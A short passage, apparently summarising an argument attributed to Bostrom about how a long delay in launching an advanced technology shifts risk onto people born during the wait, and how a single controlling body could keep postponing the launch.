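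A long delay also changes who faces the danger. About 130 million babies are born each year, so a launch delayed by ten years would expose more than a billion people who were not alive when others chose to wait. Bostrom's models leave them out, though by then they would have as much to lose as anyone. He also warns that if the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting, each new group could postpone the launch again. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but a single dominant company or an international body that controlled the date could keep postponing it.
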